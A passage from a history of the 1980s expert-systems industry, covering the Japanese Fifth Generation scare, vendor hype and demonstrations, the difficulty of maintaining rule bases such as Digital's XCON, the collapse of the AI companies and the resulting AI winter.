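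Feigenbaum stood to gain if companies were alarmed, since they were then likely to buy from firms like the two he had co-founded. This doesn't make him insincere. The Japanese project was real, and plenty of people with nothing to sell were worried about it. Meanwhile, one of his firms, IntelliCorp, was doing business with Japan. In 1983, the year the book came out, it sold $1 million of its shares to a Japanese company, CSK, along with the right to sell its software there.

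The fear led American companies and the government to spend heavily on research. Lenat recalled that America was "scared to death" of the Japanese effort. About twenty large companies each agreed to pay $2 million to $3 million a year into a joint research firm called MCC, where Lenat became principal scientist, and in 1984 Congress passed a law to protect such ventures from antitrust suits. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative at least partly in response to Japan, and Phillips reports that it gave aerospace firms $700 million to become expert in AI. INPUT also thought that much of the commercial activity in AI was a response to the Japanese "threat" (INPUT's quotation marks).

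The Japanese threat was a useful sales argument because it did not depend on any product working well. A company could accept that current expert systems were poor and still buy one for fear of being left behind. INPUT told its clients not to adopt AI just to be on the "leading edge".

The same anxiety drew companies to talks and tutorials on expert systems, for which Friedland remembered them paying very large sums from about late 1983. He remembered academic conferences starting to add trade shows at around the same time. The international AI conference in Los Angeles in 1985 drew almost 10,000 people, and he thought about 8,500 of them came for the trade show. IntelliCorp printed a manual for the employees who worked on its stand.

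### The wine adviser

Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a program called the Wine Advisor, which asked what you were planning to eat and recommended a bottle. It had about 40 rules, according to a recollection in Software Memories. One of them might have been "if the main dish is fish, then prefer a white wine".

The Wine Advisor was a working expert system, but it left out nearly everything that made such systems difficult. Software Memories notes that any shell of the time could handle tens of rules and a good one could handle hundreds, but thousands were a real test. The Wine Advisor did not have to fetch data from a company's files, and nobody had to rewrite its rules every time a product changed. Its advice was also hard to prove wrong, because the choice of wine is a matter of taste. An insurance manager who watched it would learn that M.1 could ask questions and apply rules,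 but not whether it could assess a factory's fire risk.

Software Memories recounts a suggestion that Teknowledge build a more serious demonstration, to which the company pleaded "resource constraints". This was a worrying answer from a firm whose product was supposed to make expert systems easier to build, and Software Memories concedes that it should have counted for more at the time. Phillips gives an innocent explanation, that the young company was short of staff. In this account, Teknowledge had hired salespeople straight from business school, and nobody had time to prepare something better. Corporate clients weren't impressed, and M.1 was hard to sell until its low price and ability to run on a PC won some of them over.

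Paul Harmon, who came to Teknowledge from corporate training, offers the best defence of the Wine Advisor. He thought that systems with 10 or 20 rules made excellent "job aids", checklists that lead an employee through a task, and that training departments could write them without a programmer. He recalled that the expert-system people found it absurd that anyone would want such small tools. On his view, the Wine Advisor was a fair sample of what M.1 did well. But customers wanted a system that could stand in for a specialist.

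IntelliCorp usually demonstrated KEE with a screen of moving dials, much like a modern business dashboard, which showed off its graphics better than its reasoning. Inference advertised ART as faster than its rivals, a claim that, according to Software Memories, "actually became true" some time after the company began making it.

### Who gained from high expectations

The founders and early investors gained most directly, because they could sell shares at prices that assumed years of growth. When Teknowledge went public in March 1986 at $13 a share, buyers paid 81 times its annual operating earnings. The banks that arranged such sales earned fees, and one banker who worked on raising money for Teknowledge recalls in Software Memories that it brought the largest bonus of their investment-banking career.

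Big companies often invested in other vendors while selling their own products. Texas Instruments held shares in LMI and Carnegie Group, sold its own Lisp machine at prices starting at $52,000, and offered a $3,000 shell for its personal computers. Inference's co-founder Alex Jacobson helped to start LMI and sat on its board, and Inference's shell, ART, ran on LMI's machines. INPUT complained that people were choosing problems to suit the tools.

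Market-research firms sold forecasts that attracted capital. INPUT, itself a market-research firm, included such firms among those "stirring up the pot". It mentioned a prediction that Lisp machines alone would be a $1 billion market by 1990, and asked what venture-capital firm could resist. Enthusiasm also led to government funding. Schank said a DARPA official had complained to him of having more research money than researchers to spend it on.

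In February 1986 *Business Week* ran a piece on the Gang of Four under a headline about "Computer Software That Mimics Human Reasoning", but the four companies mostly shipped expert-system shells with no knowledge in them. INPUT found a plainer error in a popular business publication, which had named a large transport company as a user of expert systems. When INPUT's researcher telephoned the company, the vice-president in charge of its computers wasn't sure what made an expert system different. He guessed that the article meant a program for dispatching vehicles, which used linear programming, a decades-old mathematical technique.

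M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter at *Science*, partly defended his fellow reporters on the 1984 panel. He argued that reporters write about what interests their readers, and that most members of the public he had met did not distinguish AI from computers in general. He advised researchers who disliked the coverage to work out what a good story about AI would look like.

### The warnings of 1984 and 1985

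The panel, titled "The Dark Ages of AI", met at the main American AI conference. Drew McDermott of Yale (not John McDermott, who wrote R1) opened it by describing a worst case. Within five years, the Pentagon's programme would collapse because its driverless vehicles did not work. Japan's project would come to nothing, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people were already using the term "AI Winter".

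Schank worried that large companies were setting up AI groups faster than anyone could train people to staff them, so some of the new experts had done little more than read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint and company presidents to complain to the Secretary of Defense's office that AI didn't work. He thought newspaper coverage hardly mattered by comparison.

Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, also worried about excessive claims, which had given the public unreasonable expectations in other fields. INPUT reports that he thought the science was thin, judging by the 1984 conference, where speakers presented only 70 papers. He would have expected 700 to 1,400 at a materials-science meeting of the same size. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the number of papers also depends on how strict the organisers are, and Schank had heard that they were accepting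 only finished work that year.

INPUT's own report was the most useful warning for prospective buyers. INPUT's main objection was that expert systems were brittle. It warned that a system "doesn't know what it doesn't know" and told managers, "They may not work, and you may not know it." INPUT also predicted that in more than 95% of cases some other method would solve the problem better and more cheaply. That figure was a guess, since INPUT says it reached its conclusions "intuitively" after reading and talking to people.

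The panel's warnings likely changed so little for several reasons, though nobody seems to have asked buyers whether they had heard them. The panel addressed AI researchers, and its transcript did not appear until autumn 1985. Its speakers also softened the message. Drew McDermott said he thought even a milder version of his scenario was unlikely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA assured the audience that level-headed people were running the government's programmes and that the money would probably continue. Two of the panellists, Schank and John McDermott, had companies of their own.

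Investors could find press coverage to support either optimism or doubt about AI. In February 1985 a Palo Alto newspaper reported that investors were losing patience with AI software. By July *Business Week* wrote that "Eager Investors Have Created a Boom in Artificial Intelligence", though it also asked whether the start-ups could deliver. Phillips found that the coverage swung like this every year or so, and saw no sign that the companies' executives wanted to calm it, because the excitement was bringing them customers and capital.

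Companies could follow INPUT's advice and still buy expert system tools. INPUT told managers to set up a research group and learn about expert systems, and a company doing that might well start with a shell and a Lisp machine. INPUT predicted that such tools would keep selling until several important systems had failed. Even IBM, Branscomb's employer, paid little attention to his doubts. Friedland remembered IBM as one of the companies whose booths reached the ceiling at the 1985 trade show in Los Angeles.

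## Why most expert systems fell out of use

INPUT had expected customers to keep buying expert-system tools until several important systems had failed. But owners quietly stopped using most systems, one at a time, over several years. Engineers who worked on the programs often blame the technology, but Gill mostly blamed management.

### Getting knowledge out of specialists

In 1987 Edward Feigenbaum asked the head of Fujitsu's research laboratories, a strong supporter of AI, what he should tell Americans about the company's experience with expert systems. "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge," he replied. Feigenbaum told this story at the 2018 reunion, in a session on the industry's decline that the Computer History Museum transcribed, although he also called the difficulty of getting knowledge a myth.

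Companies could even choose the wrong person to interview. The British consultants d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins warned in *Expert systems in UK business* that managers might put forward somebody from head office who had not done the job recently. Managers were sometimes surprised to learn how their own staff did the work. This is informed opinion, not a representative survey, because the consultants approached fifteen companies they expected to have interesting experience and left out the banks.

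Researchers found that knowledge engineers most often worked directly with the specialist, writing rules that the specialist could read and correct. Some practitioners warned that the rules would become harder to check as systems grew. If so, specialists were least able to check the largest systems, which most needed checking.

The knowledge in an expert system also had to be kept up to date. Paul Harmon, who left Teknowledge to write a newsletter on the industry, pointed out at the reunion that human experts go to conferences and read books. Harmon estimated that a knowledge base would be out of date within a year or two if nobody updated it.

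### Cases just outside the rules

An expert system cannot detect that a case lies outside its subject unless somebody has written a rule for doing so. Suppose a car-repair program has rules only for petrol engines, and someone uses it to diagnose an electric car that will not move. Every rule works as its author intended, but when the user truthfully answers that there is no petrol in the tank, the program recommends filling it.

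The former Digital engineer who commented on Software Memories saw something similar in the mid-1990s, when companies tried rule-based programs for diagnosing faults in computer networks. The best programs could process only a couple of updates a second, far too few for a real network, and the programs gave "completely absurd answers" to problems slightly beyond their rules. The engineer worked for a rival firm with a different method and had some reason to judge them harshly, but INPUT had warned managers about the same weakness in 1985.

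Doug Lenat thought expert systems fell out of use because they lacked common sense. In another transcript from the Computer History Museum, he gives the example that anyone who owns a shirt also owns its buttons, which no specialist would think to mention. In 1983 a group at Stanford tried to estimate how many such rules a program would need. One researcher worked from the number of concepts a child has learned by about age ten, another from the number of words in a dictionary, and a third from encyclopedia articles. All three arrived at roughly a million.

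Lenat's estimates for Cyc were far too low. By 2018 his company, Cycorp, had spent about $200 million on the system, which had about 25 million hand-written rules. That is only about $8 a rule, but no firm that wanted an adviser for its loan officers could have paid the total. Cyc did have paying clients, including the Cleveland Clinic, but this is stronger evidence that it was useful than that it had stopped being brittle.

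### Rules that interfere with one another

Each rule in an expert system changes the working memory that all the other rules depend on, so a new rule can affect how the existing ones behave. Vendors nevertheless presented rules as self-contained pieces of knowledge that a customer could add without touching the rest. Suppose a system for packing circuit boards has the rules "if a cabinet has an empty slot, then move a board into it from a crowded cabinet" and "if a cabinet draws too much power, then move a board out of it". Both are sensible, but on some customers' orders the engine will alternate between them and never finish.

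XCON seems to have had this problem early in its development, since the former Digital engineer recalled endless loops and a counter that forced the rules into a fixed order. In his published account, John McDermott also describes the program working through fixed stages, but he writes that Digital's specialists used the same order. Both could be true, since programmers who needed to impose an order would naturally choose the one the specialists used.

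The opportunities for trouble grow much faster than the number of rules. A program with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of them.

| XCON | Rules | Possible pairs of rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype, April 1979 | 250 | 31,125 |
| End of 1980 | 850 | 360,825 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | 3,123,750 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19,216,900 |

Most pairs of rules are unrelated. For example, a rule about cable lengths will never conflict with one about disk controllers. But it is hard for the person making a change to know which rules are related.

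### Half of XCON's rules, every year

The count of 6,200 rules comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), which also reported that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or a dozen every working day. For each one, a maintainer would have to find out what was new about a product, work out which existing rules it affected, write the change, and run test orders to check that nothing else had broken.

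Nobody seems to have published how long a change took. At half a day each, 3,100 changes would keep about seven people busy all year, and at two days each, about 28. By slowing changes, tangled rules can therefore make a program several times more expensive to run without causing more mistakes. This seems to be roughly what worried Digital. Soloway and colleagues described XCON's performance as satisfactory, but said that the program was getting harder to change.

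Maintainers were expensive to train. Polit describes a fourteen-week introductory course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, about a year in all. When Digital acquired a second program, XSEL, which helped salespeople put orders together, XCON's maintainers had no time to look after it, so the company had to train more staff. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

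Digital responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and starting to rewrite XCON in it. It planned to divide the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in some of the products, because the subject had become too complicated for any one person. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by the company's own team, cites a 1988 paper by Judith Bachant that presents RIME as early work towards a tool for acquiring knowledge. That suggests Digital had come to see upkeep and knowledge acquisition as much the same problem, which makes sense when half the knowledge is new each year.

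Bachant was also one of the three people who assessed RIME in 1987. Digital was still writing the new version, so they could assess only its potential to make upkeep easier. They could compare how the two programs were organised, but not how many hours maintainers spent on each over a year of product changes. Their assessment is a reasoned forecast, made partly by RIME's own developers, and does not show that the rewrite saved money.

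Some researchers thought Digital should have given up rules as XCON's main structure. In *Configuration Expert Systems*, Neumann examined XCON and three similar programs and concluded that configuration needed a very different design.

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, AT&T's program for configuring telephone equipment. Its developers mostly wrote descriptions of the products instead of instructions for assembling them. For example, they recorded that a certain shelf had seven slots, which two kinds of circuit pack had to share. If a developer entered something that contradicted an existing description, the software usually flagged it before anyone used the program. With a little help, engineers and business staff could also read the descriptions and catch mistakes.

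Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, and the developers could not control when they changed. A better design could make each change less work, but it could not reduce the number of changes.

### Data the systems could not use

XCON configured thousands of orders without learning anything from them. When it made a mistake, a person had to notice, work out why and rewrite a rule. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins told managers that "learning" had no meaning in the expert systems then in business use. Some software could derive rules from well-chosen examples, but the two advised that a person should always check the results.

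This also limited the jobs that expert systems could do. Software Memories attributes the scarcity of expert systems in marketing to the programs' inability to crunch data. It lists a separate weakness, the assumption that some specialist already knew the rules. A mail-order company might have records of a million past customers but no employee who could say which of them would reply to the next catalogue, so any answer would have to come from the records.

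Many systems could not read the records. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987) published a report for managers whose first chapter called expert systems "an opportunity for business now". An appendix on future developments included links to a company's mainstream computing and the merging of knowledge bases and databases. Thirty years later Herb Schorr, who had worked on expert systems at IBM, said at the reunion that a small company he was involved with still struggled to win customers because its product was hard to connect to their main software.

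AT&T linked its expert system PROSE to the mainframes that handled orders and manufacturing. For one product, preparing specifications by hand and sending them to the factory had taken seven to fourteen days. With PROSE, staff could send a valid order at the push of a button. Much of this gain came from the links rather than the system's reasoning. If PROSE had only printed the specification, someone would have had to type it in again.

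### What Gill found

These problems probably don't explain why most expert systems failed, though each is a good reason for one to fail. The main evidence is Gill's 1995 study.

Gill started from a 1987 catalogue of expert systems that companies had built in the early and mid-1980s. He located an important subset of them by telephone, collected detailed information on each, and analysed it statistically and qualitatively. About a third of the systems were still thriving in 1992.

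The expert systems that fell out of use had generally lost their users, their developers or their managers' interest, or had stalled in the move from development to long-term maintenance. Most had met their technical and economic targets.

In their British survey, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that weak commitment from senior management was holding expert systems back and that some projects depended too heavily on a single departmental manager. When large projects failed, they thought the main cause was people's reactions, not necessarily a fault in the program.

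They also found that most working systems were small and typically took three months to two years of one person's time to build. Maintaining them was a serious responsibility, but "far less onerous" than maintaining a large conventional business program. Digital's XCON is the best-documented expert system partly because it was so unusual, and a company with a 200-rule adviser did not have Digital's maintenance problem.

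Other counts are more favorable. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* searched publications and found records of 440 systems in use, nearly all from 1986 or later. But people tend to write papers about a system when it is new and working, and seldom write another when it is switched off, so the 440 are better read as systems that went into service at some point. Gill went back to check which systems were still in use.

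### Is upkeep a technical or a managerial problem?

Gill's conclusion depends on what counts as a technical failure. The survey compared systems with their objectives, which companies usually set at the start of a project. R1 met its target of getting at least 75% of orders right, but that target did not cover how hard the program would be to change in its seventh year. An expert system could meet every technical objective and still become too difficult to maintain, and its owner could honestly describe the result as a staffing problem.

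The loss of developers is the clearest example of a management problem that came partly from the technology. Payroll systems survive when their programmers leave because other programmers can read the code. If an expert system falls out of use when its developer leaves, management should have trained a successor, but the successor would have needed a scarce skill, and perhaps a year to acquire it, because of the way the program worked. User acceptance is similar. Staff who refuse to use an expert system may be stubborn, or they may be tired of typing in facts that the company's computers already hold.

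Digital managed its expert system, XCON, well. It had money, a permanent maintenance group and its own training course, and XCON survived, so good management could overcome the technical problem. But Digital still found XCON so hard to change that it invented a new programming language and started over, which few other companies could have afforded to do.

It seems that Gill was right about the immediate causes and that the technology made systems more vulnerable to them. Most of the systems surveyed were not abandoned for giving bad advice, contrary to the popular picture of expert systems as programs that never worked. They needed unusually steady and knowledgeable management, which most companies didn't provide for long. Better management would have saved many of them, and rules that an ordinary programmer could safely edit probably would have too.

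Gill's data cannot show how much each would have helped. Respondents were describing decisions made years earlier, and those who had built a system may have preferred to blame their bosses. The sample also leaves out projects that collapsed too early to reach the 1987 catalogue. There may have been many of these, and one might expect more of them to have failed for technical reasons. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, called their program one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to have gone into operation. They had an interest in presenting it as special, and the catalogue suggests that they were exaggerating, but a great many prototypes clearly never went into operation.

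It is also hard to tell whether a third of systems surviving for five years is bad without a comparable figure for conventional programs of the same age, which companies also drop.

### The systems that lasted

American Express's Authorizer's Assistant, which helped staff decide whether to approve card purchases, is probably the most famous success after XCON. At the reunion Reid Smith, formerly of the oil-services company Schlumberger, mentioned it along with programs for managing Hong Kong's railways and scheduling at the port of Singapore. In 1993 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network began using a system that linked reports of large cash transactions and applied rules to flag people and businesses that might be laundering money. Analysts then decided which leads to pursue.

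In these jobs the facts of each case mostly reached the organisation as records. A card purchase is already a transaction in a computer and a large cash deposit generates a report, so nobody had to sit at a terminal answering questions as MYCIN's doctors did. The decisions also came up constantly. If a program saves a few dollars on each of a million purchases, its owner can easily justify paying people to maintain it and will quickly notice if they leave. Neither is true of a program that a department consults twice a month, however good its advice.

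Some of the savings claimed for such systems are enormous and hard to check. Software Memories recalls a man from United Airlines telling a small conference in 1984 that a flight-pricing system the airline had built itself was bringing in more than $100 million a year. The writer assumed he had misspoken, but others in the room took him seriously.

The inference engine found a lasting market in what the software industry came to call "business rules". Harmon explained that banks and government agencies wanted to apply the procedures in their own manuals consistently, and bought software for this from former expert-system vendors. Most of the technical causes of failure were milder here. The knowledge was already in a rulebook, so nobody had to draw it out of a reluctant specialist, and changes to regulations were also written down. The rules still needed upkeep. Harmon had last heard that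 Wells Fargo, an American bank, had 300 people working on them.

This product was much less exciting than the one vendors had advertised in 1985. It applied rules the customer already had and did not claim to reproduce anyone's expertise. Harmon thought demand for the larger kind of system had never been enough to support the companies selling it. Several founders in the room disagreed, and one blamed the chief executives they had hired.

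## The fall of the expert-system companies, 1987–1995, and what it did to AI's name

The companies that had sold expert-system tools were failing publicly while their customers quietly gave up the systems one at a time. LMI, one of the two Lisp-machine makers from MIT, filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Teknowledge lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988, then merged with a supplier of factory computer systems that was also in financial trouble. Symbolics lasted until January 1993. Phillips follows thirteen AI companies, and no single cause explains what happened to all of them.

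### Ordinary computers catch up

MIT researchers built the first Lisp machines in the 1970s because ordinary computers ran Lisp programs badly. A specialised machine can command a high price only while it performs much better than general ones, and on the usual reading of Moore's law, ordinary chips double in speed every eighteen months. If a Lisp machine ran a program four times as fast as an ordinary workstation and its maker didn't improve it, workstations would catch up in three years. To keep their lead, the Lisp machine makers LMI and Symbolics had to improve as quickly as companies many times their size.

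Symbolics cut the price of its machine from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, but a Sun workstation that could run Lisp still cost about half as much. Tom Knight, who helped design the MIT machine and later worked at Symbolics, told Phillips that the Sun looked competitive only on its specification sheet, and that programmers got far more done on a Symbolics. He may well have been right, but purchasing managers had only the specification sheets to go on. In 1986 Symbolics signed ten-year leases on offices for the staff it expected to hire, but by 1987 nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one.

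In 1983 Symbolics laid off a group of programmers who were writing a version of Lisp for ordinary computers. They helped start Lucid, a company that sold such a version, and its software let a Sun workstation do much of what a Lisp machine did. But Lucid's revenue peaked at $5 million, and it also closed. Cheaper hardware was therefore only part of the problem. Few companies outside research wanted to program in Lisp on any machine.

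### The $99 shell

By 1988 Paperback Software was selling VP-Expert, a shell for the PC, for $99, less than a hundredth of the list price of Teknowledge's M.1 three years earlier. Teknowledge thought the products similar enough to sue over, but customers kept buying VP-Expert.

Edward Feigenbaum, who co-founded Teknowledge, blamed hubris. In a 2018 session on the industry's later companies, transcribed by the Computer History Museum, he said the early firms wrongly believed their software was a very big deal and hard to duplicate. Teknowledge could have licensed Stanford's shell, a version of MYCIN without the medical rules, but its chief executive spent a million dollars developing a new one.

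Feigenbaum also explained why a PC was powerful enough. Good rules reduce the number of possibilities a program has to search. If a car-repair system has a rule linking a clicking noise to a flat battery, it can check the battery first and ignore forty other parts. The inference engine then has so little to do that a slow computer can run it. This was awkward for anyone selling shells, because a shell contained no knowledge and Feigenbaum's slogan for the whole field was "in the knowledge lies the power". In another session he said, "We were selling reasoning, not answers."

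Cheap shells did not make much money either. VP-Expert had sold some 60,000 copies by early 1990, many of them to schools, but Cutter Information Corp. estimated that American vendors of small PC tools took in a total of only $6.5 million in 1989, down from $11 million the year before. The chemical company DuPont, one of the most successful users, helps to explain why. Ed Mahler of DuPont bought the cheapest PC tools he could find, gave them to the company's chemists and taught them to write their own rules. Feigenbaum says this worked. It also meant that DuPont did not need expensive software or consultants.

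### Orders from the curious

In a session on the industry's decline that the Computer History Museum transcribed, Brad Allen, who worked at Inference, remembered the company taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as its product shipped. He called this an illusion. The buyers were early adopters who wanted to learn about expert systems, and once they had, they decided that the tools were too expensive or that they would build their own.

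For the first few years, a vendor's sales look the same whether customers are just curious or will keep buying. Suppose 300 research departments each buy one $60,000 shell to try out, with purchases spread evenly over three years. The vendor earns $6 million a year and hires staff to match, but sells nothing in the fourth year unless those departments persuade the rest of their companies to buy.

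The expert-system companies mostly failed to move their products into their customers' main computing departments. Feigenbaum once tried to move IntelliCorp's product from the research group at Shell, the oil company, into its main computing department. The manager there said it had been hard enough to get the chief executive to accept the last new software, and thought that adding Lisp was crazy. Such managers were responsible for systems whose failure could cost millions in a day, so they had little to gain from an experiment.

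Government money made the misreading worse. Chuck Williams, a co-founder of Inference, told the press in 1983 that a company could not survive by selling development tools. Federal programmes then created demand for tools, and Inference released one in 1984. Phillips writes that in the late 1980s DARPA began cutting its AI spending, which had made up a large part of the market. Companies with the closest ties to the big university laboratories had won the best early contracts, and they found it hardest to switch to commercial customers. Carnegie Group lost its defence business, which had provided 40% of its revenue, as late as 1992.

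### Did finished applications do better?

Several founders concluded afterwards that they should have sold programs that already contained the knowledge for one job. Brian McCune, who built systems for the military, said that chief executives wanted their money back within a year, and he doubted the industry had ever learned to calculate that return for them. Denny Brown of Teknowledge objected that his group had done so with a program for General Motors' finance arm that looked for fraud and mismanagement in car dealers' books. Shortly before the trial version was ready, a dealer went bankrupt at a cost of $8 million. The staff ran the unfinished program on the dealer's old accounts, and it detected the problem in records from about a year before the bankruptcy. This was one case, chosen after the event, but a finance director could understand it, and a shell offered nothing comparable.

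Work like this is consultancy, which can grow only by hiring, whereas another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. Venture capitalists had invested in the hope of a software business and pressed for products, but the customers needed the consultants. Inference's consulting unit earned all of the company's profit from 1988 to 1990.

The firms that sold finished applications also fared poorly. Palladian, which sold financial advice software for $95,000 a copy, raised more than $20 million and closed in 1989. Its annual revenue never rose much above $3 million. Applied Expert Systems sold a program for personal financial planners that ran only on a specialised Xerox workstation. When a change in tax law led its main customer, Travelers Insurance, to abandon that line of business, the company's revenue dropped from more than $8 million to $2 million in a day.

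Syntelligence failed even though it seems to have done nearly everything right. Its software helped banks and insurers judge the risk of lending to or insuring mid-sized companies. It ran on the IBM mainframes its customers already had, and an initial licence cost $1 million to $3 million. By the late 1980s the company was profitable and had thousands of users. Its co-founder Peter Hart recalled that in January 1990 the managers congratulated themselves on having enough cash to last a year without a single sale. "That's exactly what happened," he said. A recession had hit financial firms hard, and their chief executives stopped approving anything they could do without. Hart closed the company in early 1991 and denies that hype, over-promising or an AI winter had anything to do with it. He is defending his own company, but its profits and the timing support his account.

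### Forecasts and sales

Cutter Information Corp.'s newsletter, edited by Paul Harmon, published forecasts for 1989 and a year later reported how they had turned out. (It also gave income figures, but two of its own totals for mid-sized tools disagree, so the unit counts are safer.)

| Tools sold in the US, 1989 | Forecast | Estimated sales | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 7,000 | 4,500 | 36% |
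| Mainframe | 400 | 237 | 41% |
| Lisp-based | 1,100 | 970 | 12% |

Much of the largest forecasting error came from a miscount of 1988 sales. The editors had believed that vendors sold 4,500 mid-sized tools that year, so their forecast of 7,000 implied growth of 56%. They later found that some of those sales were European and cut the 1988 figure to 3,500. In a market this small and secretive, even a well-informed observer could misjudge past sales by a quarter. Applying the same growth rate to the corrected figure would have given a forecast of about 5,400, so the miscount accounted for roughly 1,600 of the 2,500 missing sales.

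Forecasts for the whole AI market were far worse. Phillips found 1986 predictions for 1990 that ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, and puts actual revenue at around $400 million. The $4 billion forecast that Gill mentions was not the most optimistic. The $12 billion forecast came from the consultancy Arthur D. Little, which Harmon's newsletter listed among the larger firms building expert systems for clients, so it had the same interest in high forecasts as the vendors did. The $400 million figure is an average of press reports that disagreed widely, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

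Even so, the newsletter's editors announced in early 1990 that "the AI winter is over". They said that the weaker vendors were gone or dying and that 1991 and 1992 would be better still. They expected sales of mainframe tools to reach 400 in 1990, the same number they had forecast for 1989. Customers did want mainframe tools, and investors briefly shared the editors' optimism. AICorp, one of the two vendors the editors thought best placed, raised $21.4 million on the stock market that June. Two years later it merged with the other, Aion, and in 1995 a data-warehousing firm bought the combined company.

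### What the founders blamed

The founders who met at the museum in 2018 still had not agreed on why the expert-system companies fell. Their moderator, Burton Grad, kept asking why relational databases, which store business records and took off in the same decade, had produced companies worth tens of billions of dollars while expert systems had produced none.

Feigenbaum and Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp blamed management for the companies' failure. AI was on the fringe of business in the early 1980s, so the companies could not attract first-rate executives. IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. Friedland thought that any of the companies would still be around if someone as good as Oracle's Larry Ellison had run it.

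Harmon disagreed and blamed weak demand. He pointed out that the vendors of PC and mainframe tools were not academics, yet their markets faded at about the same time as everyone else's. The historian Thomas Haigh, who also attended, made the related point that if Ellison had failed in the database business, somebody else in it would have become a billionaire, because the opportunity was there.

Doug Lenat thought a market had existed but the tools were too hard to use. He had been an adviser to Inference and loved its shell, ART. He said customers generally began by turning off its advanced features because they did not understand them, and what remained was too weak to justify its cost. Friedland added that a month's training was hopelessly inadequate. Large companies that buy complicated business software often spend several times its price on getting it to work.

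Harmon's explanation fits the evidence best, since bad luck with executives should not strike every type of vendor at once. Founders may also find it more comfortable to blame an executive they fired than a product they designed. But the problem Lenat described may largely explain what Harmon saw. If only a few hundred people in the country can use a tool well, few companies will have reason to buy it, however many problems those people could solve with it. Brown said his successful projects had needed Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI.

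Brown also noted that database vendors shared a common language, SQL, while every expert-system vendor had its own way of writing rules. McCune doubted that this mattered. He said that companies bought databases to replace existing systems, and that expert systems were a long way from replacing anything.

### Research money and the word "AI"

The vendors clearly had a winter, but it is harder to say how far it extended to research. Phillips gives no figures for DARPA's cuts. McCune remembered a discussion in 1989 about whether the Pentagon should stop funding AI altogether. Somebody pointed out that one program for planning military supplies had saved enough to pay for 25 years of AI research, and the funding continued. Feigenbaum denied that the fading of the Japanese threat had ended the funding. He thought DARPA had only ever used the Fifth Generation project as an excuse to continue a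 programme it wanted anyway. Both men had worked on Pentagon projects, so they may have seen more continuity than a researcher whose grant ended.

The AI researcher James Hendler gave a different explanation in 2008, which Wilson summarises in *NLP Meets the World* (2025). Hendler traced the AI winter partly to American funding cuts in the 1970s, which took five to ten years to be felt because approved projects ran their course. This timing is hard to accept, because it puts much of the damage in the early 1980s, when DARPA was reportedly short of researchers to fund. More convincingly, he also argued that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to subjects where there had been less progress.

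Senator's counts of conference papers support this. From 1989 the main American AI conference had a companion event that accepted only systems in actual use. The word "expert" appeared in 22 of its 92 paper titles from 1989 to 1992 and in 15 of 67 from 1993 to 1996, a nearly unchanged share. Senator reports that over the same years expert systems vanished from the titles at the main conference. Titles are a crude measure, but researchers seem to have dropped the subject well before the people using expert systems did.

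Conference attendance would be another measure of the market's decline. Harmon said that when visitors and exhibitors stop coming to an industry's conferences, its market is closing, and that this had happened to expert systems, but he gave no attendance figures.

Researchers and companies also changed what they called their work. Senator writes that during an AI winter researchers leave "AI" out of their funding proposals and write "machine intelligence", "decision support" or "optimization" instead. Harmon's newsletter predicted in 1990 that the term "expert systems" would give way to "knowledge-based systems" within the year, partly because few of the programs had ever acted as experts. Companies began to describe themselves by the problem they solved. Inference found a good market in software for customer-service call centres, and the part of the company that sold it went public in 1995.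 Phillips took the title of her thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, from people in the industry who said they stopped calling a program AI once it succeeded. Because failed programs were still called AI, this habit made the field's reputation worse than its record.

How bad the winter seems depends on what people count. Senator dates it from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, and by that dating Harmon's newsletter declared it over near its start. Haigh had expected to hear about companies that spent investors' money without ever having a real business, and was surprised that most had paying customers and revenue in the tens of millions. In 1999 Phillips listed only three of the thirteen companies as bankrupt. Most of the others were still trading in some form, usually much smaller or inside another firm.

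### Senator's reading

Senator's 2026 paper compares the episode with the present boom in language models. He has first-hand experience of the earlier one, having built the US Treasury's system for detecting money laundering. He proposes that a technology boom can end in three ways. In disillusionment, expectations and funding collapse. In realism, excitement subsides gradually as people learn what the technology is good for. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

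He puts expert systems under disillusionment and blames researchers as well as vendors. He thinks they should have been more careful about their claims and started from customers' problems, and that many expert systems aimed at too small a part of the job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so even a perfect diagnostic program would have saved little time.

Senator does not assume that language models will go the same way. He notes that companies invested about $1 billion in AI in 1985 and more than $252 billion in 2024, and that some of the richest companies now make the specialised hardware, where small firms once did. He hoped for realism but would not rule out explosion. He wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and models have become far more capable since.

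His account suggests that expert systems had two of his endings at once. The companies and the name ended in disillusionment, while the technique ended in realism, because database vendors built rule processing into their products. Feigenbaum saw this coming in the mid-1980s, when some people from Oracle attended one of his all-day tutorials. At the afternoon coffee break they said, "Oh, is that all you guys have?" and told him they could put it inside their own system.

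## The first assistants for home and office computers, 1987–2001

While the expert-system companies were selling to large organisations, Apple and Microsoft began promising anyone who used a computer an assistant that would work out what they wanted, then do it or explain how. Apple started with a film about a machine that did not exist. In the 1990s it released the Newton, a handheld computer that read handwriting, and Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated paperclip.

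### The Knowledge Navigator

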